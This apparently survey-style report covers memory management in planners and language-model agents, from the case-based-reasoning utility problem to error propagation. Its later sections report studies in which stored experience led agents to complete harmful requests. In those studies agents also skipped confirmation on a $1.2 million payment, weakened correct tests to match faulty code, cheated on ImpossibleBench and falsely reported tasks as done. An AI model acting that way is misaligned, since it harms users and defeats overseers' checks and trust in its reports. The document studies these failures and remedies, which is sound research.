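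Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a planner examines N states without learned knowledge and M states with it, and looking up the possible actions takes time a at each state. Learning then saves (N − M) × a. If searching the learned knowledge once takes time r, the planner loses more than it gains when

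M × r > (N − M) × a, for control rules

r > (N − M) × a, for cases

The difference arises because the planner tests its rules at every state but retrieves a case only once per problem. If learning cuts the search from 1,000 states to 100 and a is one millisecond, rules stop being worthwhile once testing them takes more than 9 milliseconds per state, whereas a case-based planner can spend up to 900 milliseconds on retrieval. This makes it much more resistant to the problem, but not immune, because retrieval time keeps growing with the case base while the possible saving is limited. Faster hardware only postpones the problem, because even on an ideal parallel computer, the time needed to pick the best case grows with the logarithm of the number of cases (Francis and Ram, 1993, *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning*).

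Minton's solution was to estimate what each rule was worth and discard those with a negative value:

utility = frequency of use × average saving − cost of matching

Zito-Wolf's 1991 review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated and solved problems two to three times as fast with them. Markovitch and Scott, in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, found that most of what their program learned had negative value, even though it was correct and came from similar problems. Deleting items at random sometimes improved performance substantially.

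In these programs, too much knowledge only wastes time. Deleting knowledge is also fairly safe, because if PRODIGY discards a useful rule, it can still solve the problem by searching longer.

### Deleting cases without losing solutions

Many case-based planners cannot plan from scratch. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) pointed out that deleting the wrong case can leave such a planner permanently unable to solve some problems. They wanted to shrink the case base without reducing the planner's *competence*, the range of problems it can solve.

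Their method uses two measures. The *coverage* of a case is the set of problems that the planner can solve by adapting it. The *reachability* of a problem is the set of cases that the planner could adapt to solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so Smyth and Keane use the stored cases as a sample:

Coverage(c) = the stored cases whose problems c can solve

Reachable(c) = the stored cases that can solve c's problem

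Here is an invented case base with five deliveries. The planner can change the town on a van route and remove a refueling stop from a plan, but it can't add one.

| Case | Delivery | Coverage | Reachable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By plane, with a refueling stop | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | By direct flight | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | By van to a northern town | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | By van to a southern town | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
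| 5 | By ferry while the airport was closed | 5 | 5 |

Cases 1 and 5 are *pivotal*, because no other case can solve their problems. Case 2 is *auxiliary*, because case 1 covers everything case 2 covers and more. Cases 3 and 4 form a *support group*, because the planner can lose either one but not both. *Spanning* cases, the fourth category, overlap with regions that other cases cover and become important only if one of those cases disappears.

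Smyth and Keane's *footprint deletion* removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last. In the example, it deletes case 2 and then case 3 or 4, and the three remaining cases can still solve all five problems. If it deletes case 4, case 3 becomes pivotal.

Minton's formula could give the opposite result. Suppose matching a case takes one second per order. The planner uses the direct flight case for 60 orders in 100 and saves five seconds each time, so the case's utility is 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 seconds. It uses the ferry case for one order in 100 and saves a minute, so that case's utility is 0.01 × 60 − 1 = −0.4 seconds. Under the formula, the planner keeps the redundant flight case and deletes the ferry case. The next time the airport closes, a planner that can work from scratch spends an extra minute planning, but one that can't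 is unable to deliver the parcel.

Smyth and Keane tested four deletion policies on a program that estimated house prices. The program started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store at most 75 as it learned. Both versions of footprint deletion kept competence at 100%. Random deletion reduced it to 86%, and deletion by utility to 80%. One footprint version used Minton's formula to choose among cases in the same category, so a planner can take speed into account without giving up coverage. *Remembering to Add* later proposed choosing which cases to add instead of which to delete.

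Footprint deletion protects unusual cases better than a rule that counts how often the planner uses them. But its estimates depend on future problems resembling the stored ones, and Smyth and Keane say the method will work less well if they don't. Suppose the van in case 4 was refrigerated. No stored delivery needed refrigeration, so cases 3 and 4 look interchangeable, and the planner may delete case 4. If somebody then orders vaccines, the planner no longer has the one precedent that could have helped.

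The method also doesn't test whether a stored solution was correct. A flawed case that no other case can replace counts as pivotal, so it would be among the last cases deleted.

### Which runs to store

Language-model agents have a larger problem with flawed cases, because they often store their own answers without knowing whether they were right. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the effect on three agents:

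- a medical-records agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient data, with 2,392 tasks and 100 starting records;
- a driving agent that predicts a car's path over the next three seconds, with 2,000 tasks and 180 starting records;
- an intrusion-detection agent that identifies the type of attack in network traffic, with 1,200 tasks and 100 starting records.

Each agent worked through its tasks in sequence under four storage policies. With *fixed memory*, it stored nothing new, and under the second policy it stored every run. The other two policies used *selective addition*, storing only the runs that passed an evaluator. The weak evaluator relied on a language model's judgment, which for the medical-records agent was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict evaluator compared the output with the correct answer, to imitate a careful human reviewer.

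| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every run | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Runs that passed the weak check | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Runs that passed the strict check | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for intrusion detection. The medical-records agent ended with 2,411 records under this policy and did worse than it had with 100. With strict selection, it kept 1,012 records and nearly tripled its success rate.

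Even a weak check helped the medical-records agent a great deal, but it wasn't enough for the driving agent, which did worse with 1,161 records approved by a language model than with its original 180 from real driving data. The strict results show what selection could achieve with a nearly perfect reviewer, but an agent at work seldom has the correct answer to compare with, and might not need the precedent if it did.

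### How a copied mistake spreads

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to *experience following*, in which an agent whose current task closely resembles a retrieved one produces output that closely resembles the stored output. For the medical-records agent, they measured the similarity of tasks with embeddings and the similarity of outputs with a program that detects copied code. As memory grew, the agents found closer matches, and their outputs became more like the stored ones.

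This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Similar questions usually have similar correct answers, so two competent programmers working separately would also produce similar code. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored paths with the ones the drivers had actually taken. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored paths had been affecting new predictions.

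The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the weak check. Xiong and colleagues call this *error propagation*. The agent repeats a stored error and saves the new run, which passes the error on to later tasks. With strict selection, the gap gradually closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent was slightly ahead of the version with the true paths.

A simple calculation shows how such a loop can make an agent worse than it would be without memory. Suppose an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong when it works alone. With memory, it copies a precedent 90% of the time. If the precedent is wrong, so is the copy, and if the precedent is right, the agent still makes a mistake in adapting it 5% of the time. If e is the share of stored records that are wrong, the error rate on the next batch of tasks is

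0.9 × (e + 0.05 × (1 − e)) + 0.1 × 0.2

With a perfect memory, e is 0 and the agent gets only 6.5% of tasks wrong. If each batch becomes the memory for the next one, the error rate rises to 12.1%, then 16.8%, then 20.9%, and settles at about 45%. If somebody removes the wrong records after every batch, the rate stays at 6.5%. The calculation doesn't account for real agents sometimes noticing and correcting a bad precedent. But it shows that a memory that starts out perfect can become harmful, and that the benefit in the first few batches may hide the problem.

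Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best ones. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends. Current models may make fewer mistakes or detect more of the mistakes stored in memory, so the effects may not be the same size in those models.

### Deletion by use and by results

Some records that pass the check may still be poor precedents. Xiong and colleagues describe *misaligned experience replay*, in which a stored task closely resembles the current one but its solution gives the agent little useful guidance. The agent then has to rely more on its own reasoning, so its output differs from the stored one. This is the same mismatch between surface and structural similarity, detected after the agent has produced its output.

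The researchers tested two deletion rules and a combination of them. *Periodic deletion* removes a record that the agent has rarely or never retrieved since the last check. The medical-records agent checked every 200 tasks and deleted records it hadn't used at all. *History-based deletion* removes a record after at least five retrievals if

average result of the tasks that used it ≤ β

where a result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is a chosen threshold. (The driving agent used the average error in its predicted paths instead.) The researchers write the combined rule as a product, which would delete only records that fail both tests. But the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so their program probably deleted those that failed either one.

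| Evaluator | Deletion | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 31.35% | 37.04% | 60.67% |
| Weak | Periodic | 30.30% | 36.39% | 59.58% |
| Weak | History-based | 32.04% | 34.02% | 53.08% |
| Weak | Combined | 29.52% | 35.63% | 53.83% |
| Strict | None | 38.89% | 50.94% | 63.33% |
| Strict | Periodic | 39.04% | 50.94% | 61.83% |
| Strict | History-based | 42.65% | 51.81% | 67.67% |
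| Strict | Combined | 42.88% | 49.81% | 63.50% |

Periodic deletion removed most of the records with little effect on success. With the strict evaluator, the medical-records agent did as well with 302 records as with 1,012. History-based deletion improved all three agents when the evaluator was strict.

With the weak evaluator, history-based deletion lowered the intrusion-detection agent's success rate from 60.67% to 53.08%. The agent ended with 1,115 records, slightly more than the 1,083 it had without deletion, so a shortage of records doesn't explain the drop. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the language model lacked the specialized knowledge to judge the answers and sometimes removed good examples. Under this policy the evaluator also decides which records to add, so its errors affect both additions and deletions.

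A record's average result can also be a poor measure of its usefulness. The medical-records agent retrieved four records per task, and all four got the same credit or blame. Zito-Wolf noticed a similar problem in PRODIGY, where ineffective rules could reduce the savings credited to good ones. A record may also have a low average because it covers a hard kind of question. With the strict evaluator, the medical-records agent's threshold was 70%, although it solved only about 40% of its tasks.

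The researchers also tested a *shift in task distribution*, a change in which kinds of task are common. They sorted the medical and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group after another. The agents usually succeeded about as often as they did without the shift, and the driving agent with strict selection did better. For the medical-records agent, the combined rule worked better than history-based deletion, perhaps because it removed records from the previous group sooner.

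This is encouraging for an agent that moves from one familiar kind of task to another. But the correct answer to each task stayed the same, and the strict evaluator always had access to it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an old solution stops working.

### Rules that come back after deletion

Repeated rewriting can degrade an agent's lessons, but a bad lesson can also return after somebody deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. Suppose a delivery agent has a mistaken rule that every flight must stop at airport B. It follows the rule for a month and records its flights, all of which stop at B. Somebody then deletes the rule. When the agent next searches its records for lessons, it finds that every successful flight stopped at B and writes the rule again.

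Deleting a rule removes neither the trajectories it influenced nor any other rules the agent has already drawn from them. Wang and colleagues break the chance of a bad rule returning into three factors:

chance of storing a new bad rule this way = q × α × η

Here q is the probability that the agent draws its lesson from trajectories recorded under a bad rule, α is the probability that the new rule is then bad as well, and η is the probability that the agent stores it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, then each time the agent writes a rule, there is a 16% chance that it stores a bad rule learned from an earlier bad one. A policy that reduces any of the three probabilities to zero prevents this. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it doesn't show that bad rules multiply in practice.

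The researchers' own method, Anti-Persistence, sets η to zero by never storing rules. The agent keeps trajectories and their outcomes, writes fresh guidance for each task, and discards it afterward:

1. It finds up to ten similar past tasks in a log of how the agent used its memory and whether it succeeded.
2. It uses the log to choose one of four modes. *None* passes old trajectories to the agent unchanged. *Imitation* extracts useful patterns of action from successes, *strategic* draws an overall plan from them, and *corrective* lists mistakes to avoid, based on failures.
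3. It retrieves up to five trajectories that suit the mode, plus one success for contrast in corrective mode, and writes the guidance if the mode calls for it.
4. After the task, it stores the trajectory and outcome and throws the guidance away.

To choose a mode, the agent calculates a score for each:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks the agent found, and n is how many of them used that mode. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if writing guidance took an extra call to the language model. More similar and more recent tasks get more weight in the average. The second term favors modes the agent has rarely tried. With ten similar tasks, it adds 0.54 to a mode used twice and 0.38 to one used four times.

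Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence succeeded in 59.9% of tasks. Agents that stored only trajectories succeeded in 53.5%, those that stored only rules and other lessons in 49.0%, and those that stored both in 49.3%. Anti-Persistence also made the fewest calls to the language model, at about 9.3 per task, but agents that stored only trajectories made only slightly more, at about 9.5.

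A more direct test compared Anti-Persistence with a version that stored its guidance for later use. Storing the guidance lowered success in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, success fell by 28.0 points in ALFWorld and 12.3 in WebShop, and with Qwen3-Coder-Next it fell by 3.3 and 6.7. This is good evidence against keeping every piece of guidance, but the harm may have come from reusing old guidance directly rather than from deleted errors returning.

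The evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. After the runs, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on those where it didn't. In most of six settings, lessons drawn from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld. But the earlier and later lessons might both have been flagged because they concerned the same difficult tasks. The researchers describe the result as an association, and because they give no group sizes, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

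It is also unclear whether agents should discard every lesson. In a separate WebShop test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before the agent stored it, and success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the reviewed skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Discarding guidance doesn't fully stop errors from building up either, because a mistake in temporary guidance can still affect a trajectory, which the agent keeps and may learn from later.

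### The same memory with different models

The ALFWorld results also show how much a memory's effect depends on the model that uses it. In the table below, ReAct is an agent that keeps no memory between tasks.

| Model | ReAct | ExpeL | Trajectory memory | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 7.2% | 41.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
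| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

ExpeL, which stores both insights and successful trajectories, cut Llama's success rate by three quarters but raised the other two models' by 18 and 24 points. Llama's results with trajectories show that it could benefit from memory, and ExpeL helped it slightly in WebShop. Perhaps Llama wrote worse insights about household tasks or applied good ones badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each model learned from its own runs. Swapping memories between models would help tell them apart.

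This also limits what a developer can conclude from testing a memory system with one model. If a weaker model fails more often, it has fewer good runs to learn from, and its mistakes enter the memory it uses next.

### Rare problems and changed rules

Deleting records can help an agent with an unusual problem by making the right record easier to find. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes *functional forgetting*, in which a record is still in memory but newer ones outrank it in every search. When the airport closes, an agent with thousands of flight records may retrieve four of them and miss the record of the ferry delivery. Removing redundant flight records makes the agent more likely to retrieve the ferry record.

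The simplest deletion rule could just as easily remove the ferry record and keep the flight records. If the airport closes once in a thousand orders, the agent probably won't retrieve the ferry record between one check and the next. Deleting it would barely change the agent's average success rate, so the results for periodic deletion can't rule out this kind of loss. A language-model agent can still attempt the task without a precedent, so the loss is less serious than it would be for Smyth and Keane's program, but the agent may repeat mistakes that the earlier run had uncovered.

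Checking coverage before deleting a record would reduce this risk. In a case-based planner, the adaptation rules determine whether one case can solve another's problem. A language-model agent has no such rules, so the most reliable test would be to give it one record and have it attempt the other's task. Testing 1,000 records against each other this way could take nearly a million trials. A precaution that requires less computation is to move rarely used records to an archive that the agent searches only when its main memory has no close match.

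Changes in causal rules are harder to handle, because a deletion rule based on results responds only after failures. Suppose airport C starts holding parcels in customs, and the agent has a record that led to 20 successful deliveries there. With a threshold of 70%, the rule keeps the record through eight failures and deletes it after the ninth, when its success rate falls to 20/29, or 69%. Similar records may then take its place, and they must also fail before the rule deletes them. The more often a precedent has worked, the longer it takes to delete once it stops working. Counting only recent results would shorten the delay, but a rarely used record might then have too few results to judge.

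## When past success makes an agent less careful

A long run of successes keeps a precedent in memory and may also affect how carefully an agent acts. Suppose the delivery agent has records of 200 parcels that it loaded, flew and unloaded without trouble. It once turned away a parcel that was leaking battery acid, but it stores only completed deliveries, so it has no record of the refusal. When the next leaking parcel arrives, the agent retrieves instructions for loading parcels and nothing about when to refuse one.

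Records of success also often omit the conditions that made an action safe. Loading those parcels was right partly because none of them leaked, but a trajectory rarely records that a hazard was absent. Lee and colleagues note that a label of success or failure doesn't show which actions caused the outcome, so a model that writes lessons has to infer which ones mattered and under what conditions. Precedents can therefore lead an agent to complete a task it should have refused, or to act when it should have asked first.

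### Fewer refusals after harmless work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies from its runs. They then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code. Adding the strategies to the prompt, without changing the model, lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

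That result comes from one model and one memory system. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. The agents built workflows from harmless web or household tasks, and the researchers then gave them harmful requests. The table shows how often four of the models carried out such requests before and after they had workflows to draw on.

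| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Other risky web tasks | Hazardous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Some of the increases were small, and there were only 100 browser tasks, so the consistent rise is more convincing than any single figure. When agents added lessons continually instead, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level.

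In one household task, an agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It had retrieved three sensible lessons, none of which mentioned fire: activate key components such as lighting, locate objects before moving them, and break a task into steps. The agent cited all three and planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet.

When memory turns a safe response into an unsafe one, it doesn't always mean that the agent became less careful. Zhao and colleagues had annotators read the cases where this happened. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, 39% of the cases came mainly from memory helping the agent format its plan correctly. Its earlier response may have been safe only because the plan didn't work. For GPT-4o on browser tasks, the figure was 5%.

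In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in five other models. They gave agents skills from harmless tasks, which raised the agents' success on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points and raised the share of harmful requests on which they took an unsafe action by the same amount. The unsafe-action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Skills written by experts raised it by 12.7 points, so poor note-taking by agents can't be the whole explanation.

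For one of the models, Qwen3-30B, 50 of 151 previously safe runs became unsafe with skills, while 11 of 165 previously unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent did something unsafe but failed to finish the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed those runs.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

An agent can also learn to pursue whatever earned good feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In customer service, where past refunds had coincided with high ratings, an agent might offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In a medical case, a user had been shot, and an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

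Across seven models, the average rate of such responses was 71.8% with memory and zero without it. The researchers wrote the histories to create this temptation, so the figure doesn't show how often it would arise in ordinary work.

Researchers let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers used only ten test requests at each point, so the evidence that the decline was sudden is suggestive at best, but a single rewarded mistake could plausibly become a policy this way.

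### Permission that outlives the task

A user can also have good reason to remove a precaution in one situation, but the agent can then drop it in others. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me," and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent faced a high-stakes task with a hidden reason to check with the user first.

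One task was to apply the settings for a $1.2 million payment run that would send the money to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten trials. When its memory included a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation," it applied the settings in all ten.

The table shows the share of runs in which agents acted without checking, across 100 everyday scenarios. In the middle column, agents had a transcript of the original chore instead of their own note.

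| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish overgeneralizing when writing a note from overgeneralizing when acting on it. Let c₀ be the situation in which the user gave permission. A careful note stores the pair (act without asking, c₀), while a careless one stores only "act without asking." If acting without asking is safe in c₀ and harmful everywhere else, an agent that follows the careful note exactly never does harm. One that follows the careless note does harm with probability

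P(x ≠ c₀)

where x is the situation it meets next. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction.

Better notes would not solve the whole problem, however. The transcripts preserved the original situation but still made agents less careful. Even notes that the judge rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes also made it act unsafely more often.

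The effect came closest to failing to replicate in Fable 5, whose rate rose by only a few points here. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating, Fable 5 cheated in 19% of runs after ten legitimate repairs to outdated tests, compared with 18% without memory. However, many runs hit a length limit, and among those that finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%. Opus 4.8, which had been fairly careful about permissions, went from 29% to 74% over all runs. A newer model may therefore resist one kind of misleading memory but not another.

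All the test tasks were designed to fall outside the situations in which the agents had formed their memories. The experiments show that past success can make an agent less careful, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Experience in place of checking

Agents may stop checking even if nobody tells them to. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models schedule events, set priorities and do similar tasks, then changed the software without telling them. In some cases, a command stayed valid but changed meaning, so that priority 1, for example, might go from highest to lowest. This is the same kind of change as the customs hold at airport C.

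When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, while outdated experience from the other version lowered it to 23%. In 92% of the failed runs with outdated experience, agents told the user that the task was done.

When the documentation was complete and was the only place that listed a renamed field, agents without experience looked the field up in every run. Agents with experience searched the documentation in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Skipping the search is efficient while nothing has changed, but it prevents agents from discovering changes that only the documentation lists.

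### Copying, encouragement or too much text

Memory might make an agent less careful because the agent copies a particular action from it, because it makes the agent more inclined to complete tasks in general, or because the extra text weakens the effect of the agent's safety instructions. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and several of the experiments help to distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by removing the retrieved lessons and expanding the agent's instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks without memory, 51% with lessons, and 38% with the expanded instructions. The other models' rates with expanded instructions were also close to their rates without memory. But the more detailed instructions could have made the agents more careful, which would hide some harm from the extra length.

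Zhang and colleagues used a more neutral control, text unrelated to the task. They also compared skills that matched the request with skills drawn at random from the same collection. These are the average unsafe-action rates for five models:

| Benchmark | Nothing added | Unrelated text | Random skills | Matched skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 55.2% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| Tasks using online tools | 24.7% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 30.9% |
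| Longer computer tasks | 49.5% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 58.5% |

Unrelated text never raised the average rate, so length is a poor explanation. Random skills, which should provide general encouragement but little usable guidance, raised the rate above the level for unrelated text on two of the three benchmarks. Matched skills raised it further on all three. Relevant guidance therefore seems to matter more than encouragement here, though a random household skill may contain useful actions because many household tasks involve finding, opening and moving things.

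Results from removing the step-by-step procedures from matched skills support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-30B, the removal lowered the unsafe-action rate on household tasks from 86.7% to 67.3%, slightly below the 71.3% rate without skills. It also shortened the text, but the other controls make it unlikely that length explains the drop.

The clearest example of copying comes from Liang and colleagues' experiments with broken safeguards. Agents first updated outdated tests for code that worked correctly. They then faced correct tests and faulty code. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. With notes from the earlier repairs, Opus 4.7 weakened the correct test in 77% of runs, compared with 12% without memory. In 79% of the weakened tests across five models, the agent changed the expected answer to match the faulty output, the same repair that had been right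 before.

Copying can't explain the results on permission so easily. A note about deleting a file contains no procedure for canceling a patient's care visit, yet notes from coding chores made agents about as careless on everyday tasks as on coding. The agents carried over a general instruction to go ahead. They seem capable of both errors, copying old steps and applying old permission too broadly, and which one matters more probably depends on whether the memory contains steps that fit the new task.

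### Recording caution

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to rely too heavily on its memory. Shao and colleagues labeled memories as "for reference only" and told the agent to decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases about refunds and other rewards, the average rate of bad responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. General safety instructions also had limited effect in *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories. They reduced harmful responses to questions from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round but didn't help with workflows.

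Another option is to store refusals. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent memories of refusing 50 harmful tasks, completing them, or both. Completed runs made the agent steadily less safe. Refusals largely prevented the decline, even when mixed with completed runs, but they also made the agent fail more of its harmless tasks because it hadn't learned well enough when to refuse.

This trade-off may be avoidable. *Membrane* (2026) adds a memory to a guard, a separate program that decides whether to block a request. On one set of harmless prompts, the memory reduced wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 9.1%, and the guard still blocked about 90% of plainly harmful prompts. Refusals might work better as precedents if each were paired with a similar request that the agent was right to accept, so that the agent could compare the two.

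Agents can also copy caution from a successful run. Xu and colleagues wrote some of the earlier tasks themselves instead of having the agent do them. When this history included a step to read back the saved result, agents read back their own results in 84% of runs after the software changed, and 88% of the runs succeeded. When the history left out that step, the figures were 17% and 58%. Summaries that keep only the actions needed to finish a task could easily omit this step, because it changes nothing when nothing has gone wrong.

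Zhang and colleagues kept the skills unchanged and added a checker that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. When Qwen3-30B used skills on household tasks, the checker reduced its unsafe-action rate from 86.7% to 44.0%. Its success on harmless tasks fell from 70.3% to 67.6%, still above the 62.2% it achieved without skills or a checker. People can also exploit an agent's trust in memory by planting harmful records. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced the resulting harm in later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0% by checking skills both when agents wrote them and when they retrieved them.

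Near misses are harder to record because the outcome makes them look like successes. If the delivery agent skips an inspection and the parcel happens to be safe, the agent remembers another fast, successful delivery. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tries to address this problem by instructing the model to judge, before writing a lesson, whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome." By that standard, skipping the inspection was a mistake, and the agent could store it as a warning.

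## Checks before and during reuse

A stored warning covers only dangers someone has already noticed. A planner can also test a precedent by checking whether the conditions that made it work still hold. This requires a record of those conditions, which a bare list of actions doesn't provide. CHEF's warnings and DERSNLP+EBL's censors recorded why a precedent had failed, while an older method recorded what each step was for.

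### What each step supplies

STRIPS made plans for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored each finished plan in a *triangle table*, which links every step to the facts it needs and to the steps that make those facts true. Here is the same information, in a simpler layout, for the parcel plan from the start of this report.

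| Step | Needs from the starting state | Needs from earlier steps | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly from A to B | plane at A; B is an airport | nothing | plane at B, for steps 2 and 3 |
| 2. Load parcel at B | parcel at B | plane at B | parcel in plane, for step 4 |
| 3. Fly from B to C | C is an airport | plane at B | plane at C, for step 4 |
| 4. Unload parcel at C | nothing | parcel in plane; plane at C | parcel at C, the goal |

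A program can use this to work out which facts must hold at any given step for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes and colleagues call each such set a *kernel*.

| Continue from | Facts that must hold now |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | plane at A; parcel at B; B and C are airports |
| Step 2 | plane at B; parcel at B; C is an airport |
| Step 3 | plane at B; parcel in plane; C is an airport |
| Step 4 | plane at C; parcel in plane |
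| Nothing left to do | parcel at C |

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had already described PLANEX, the program that carried out the robot's plans. Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the bottom of the list up and continues from the first one that holds. If the plane is already at B, PLANEX skips the first flight. If loading fails and the parcel is still at B, it tries loading again. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

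The stored plan also contains variables in place of particular rooms and boxes, so PLANEX can substitute one object for another. If the door to the target room is locked, the robot may be able to get there through a different room. In the parcel example, PLANEX could replace B with D if the parcel turned up at airport D.

But replacing every name with a variable would be a mistake. Fikes and colleagues give the example of a plan that pushes two boxes to different places. If STRIPS reused the plan with the same box in both roles, it would conclude that the box could be in two places at once. The original plan worked partly because the boxes were different, a condition nobody had needed to write down. When their program generalizes a plan, it detects this kind of problem and adds the missing condition to the table.

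*A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) describes an old film of the robot that shows the method at work. The laboratory's founder moves the boxes while the robot is following a plan, and PLANEX recovers.

Making the tables took between one and three and a half minutes per plan on the computers of 1972. In a sequence of five problems that Fikes and colleagues designed to illustrate reuse, stored plans cut the total time for the fourth from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds and made it possible to solve the fifth. On the third problem, stored plans saved only 29 seconds out of seven minutes.

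### Repairing one broken support

PLANEX can skip steps, repeat them or apply them to other objects, but it can't insert a new step in the middle of a plan. Kambhampati and Hendler's planner, PRIAR, can. It stores each link between steps as a record with four parts:

⟨effect, step that supplies it, condition, step that needs it⟩

The complete set of links is the plan's *validation structure*, which amounts to an explanation of why the plan works. When PRIAR reuses a plan, it looks for links that no longer hold in the new problem.

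Suppose the parcel is at a depot without a runway, and there is a truck that can drive from the depot to B. None of the kernels holds, because the parcel isn't at an airport, in the plane or at its destination. But a check of the individual links finds only one that has failed:

⟨parcel at B, starting state, parcel at B, load parcel⟩

The plane is still at A, both B and C are still airports, and every link between two steps is intact. PRIAR keeps all four steps and adds a task, "get the parcel to B," before the loading step. The ordinary planner then works out how to do that, here by loading the truck, driving to B and unloading. If there are several ways, PRIAR favors the one it estimates will disturb the rest of the plan least.

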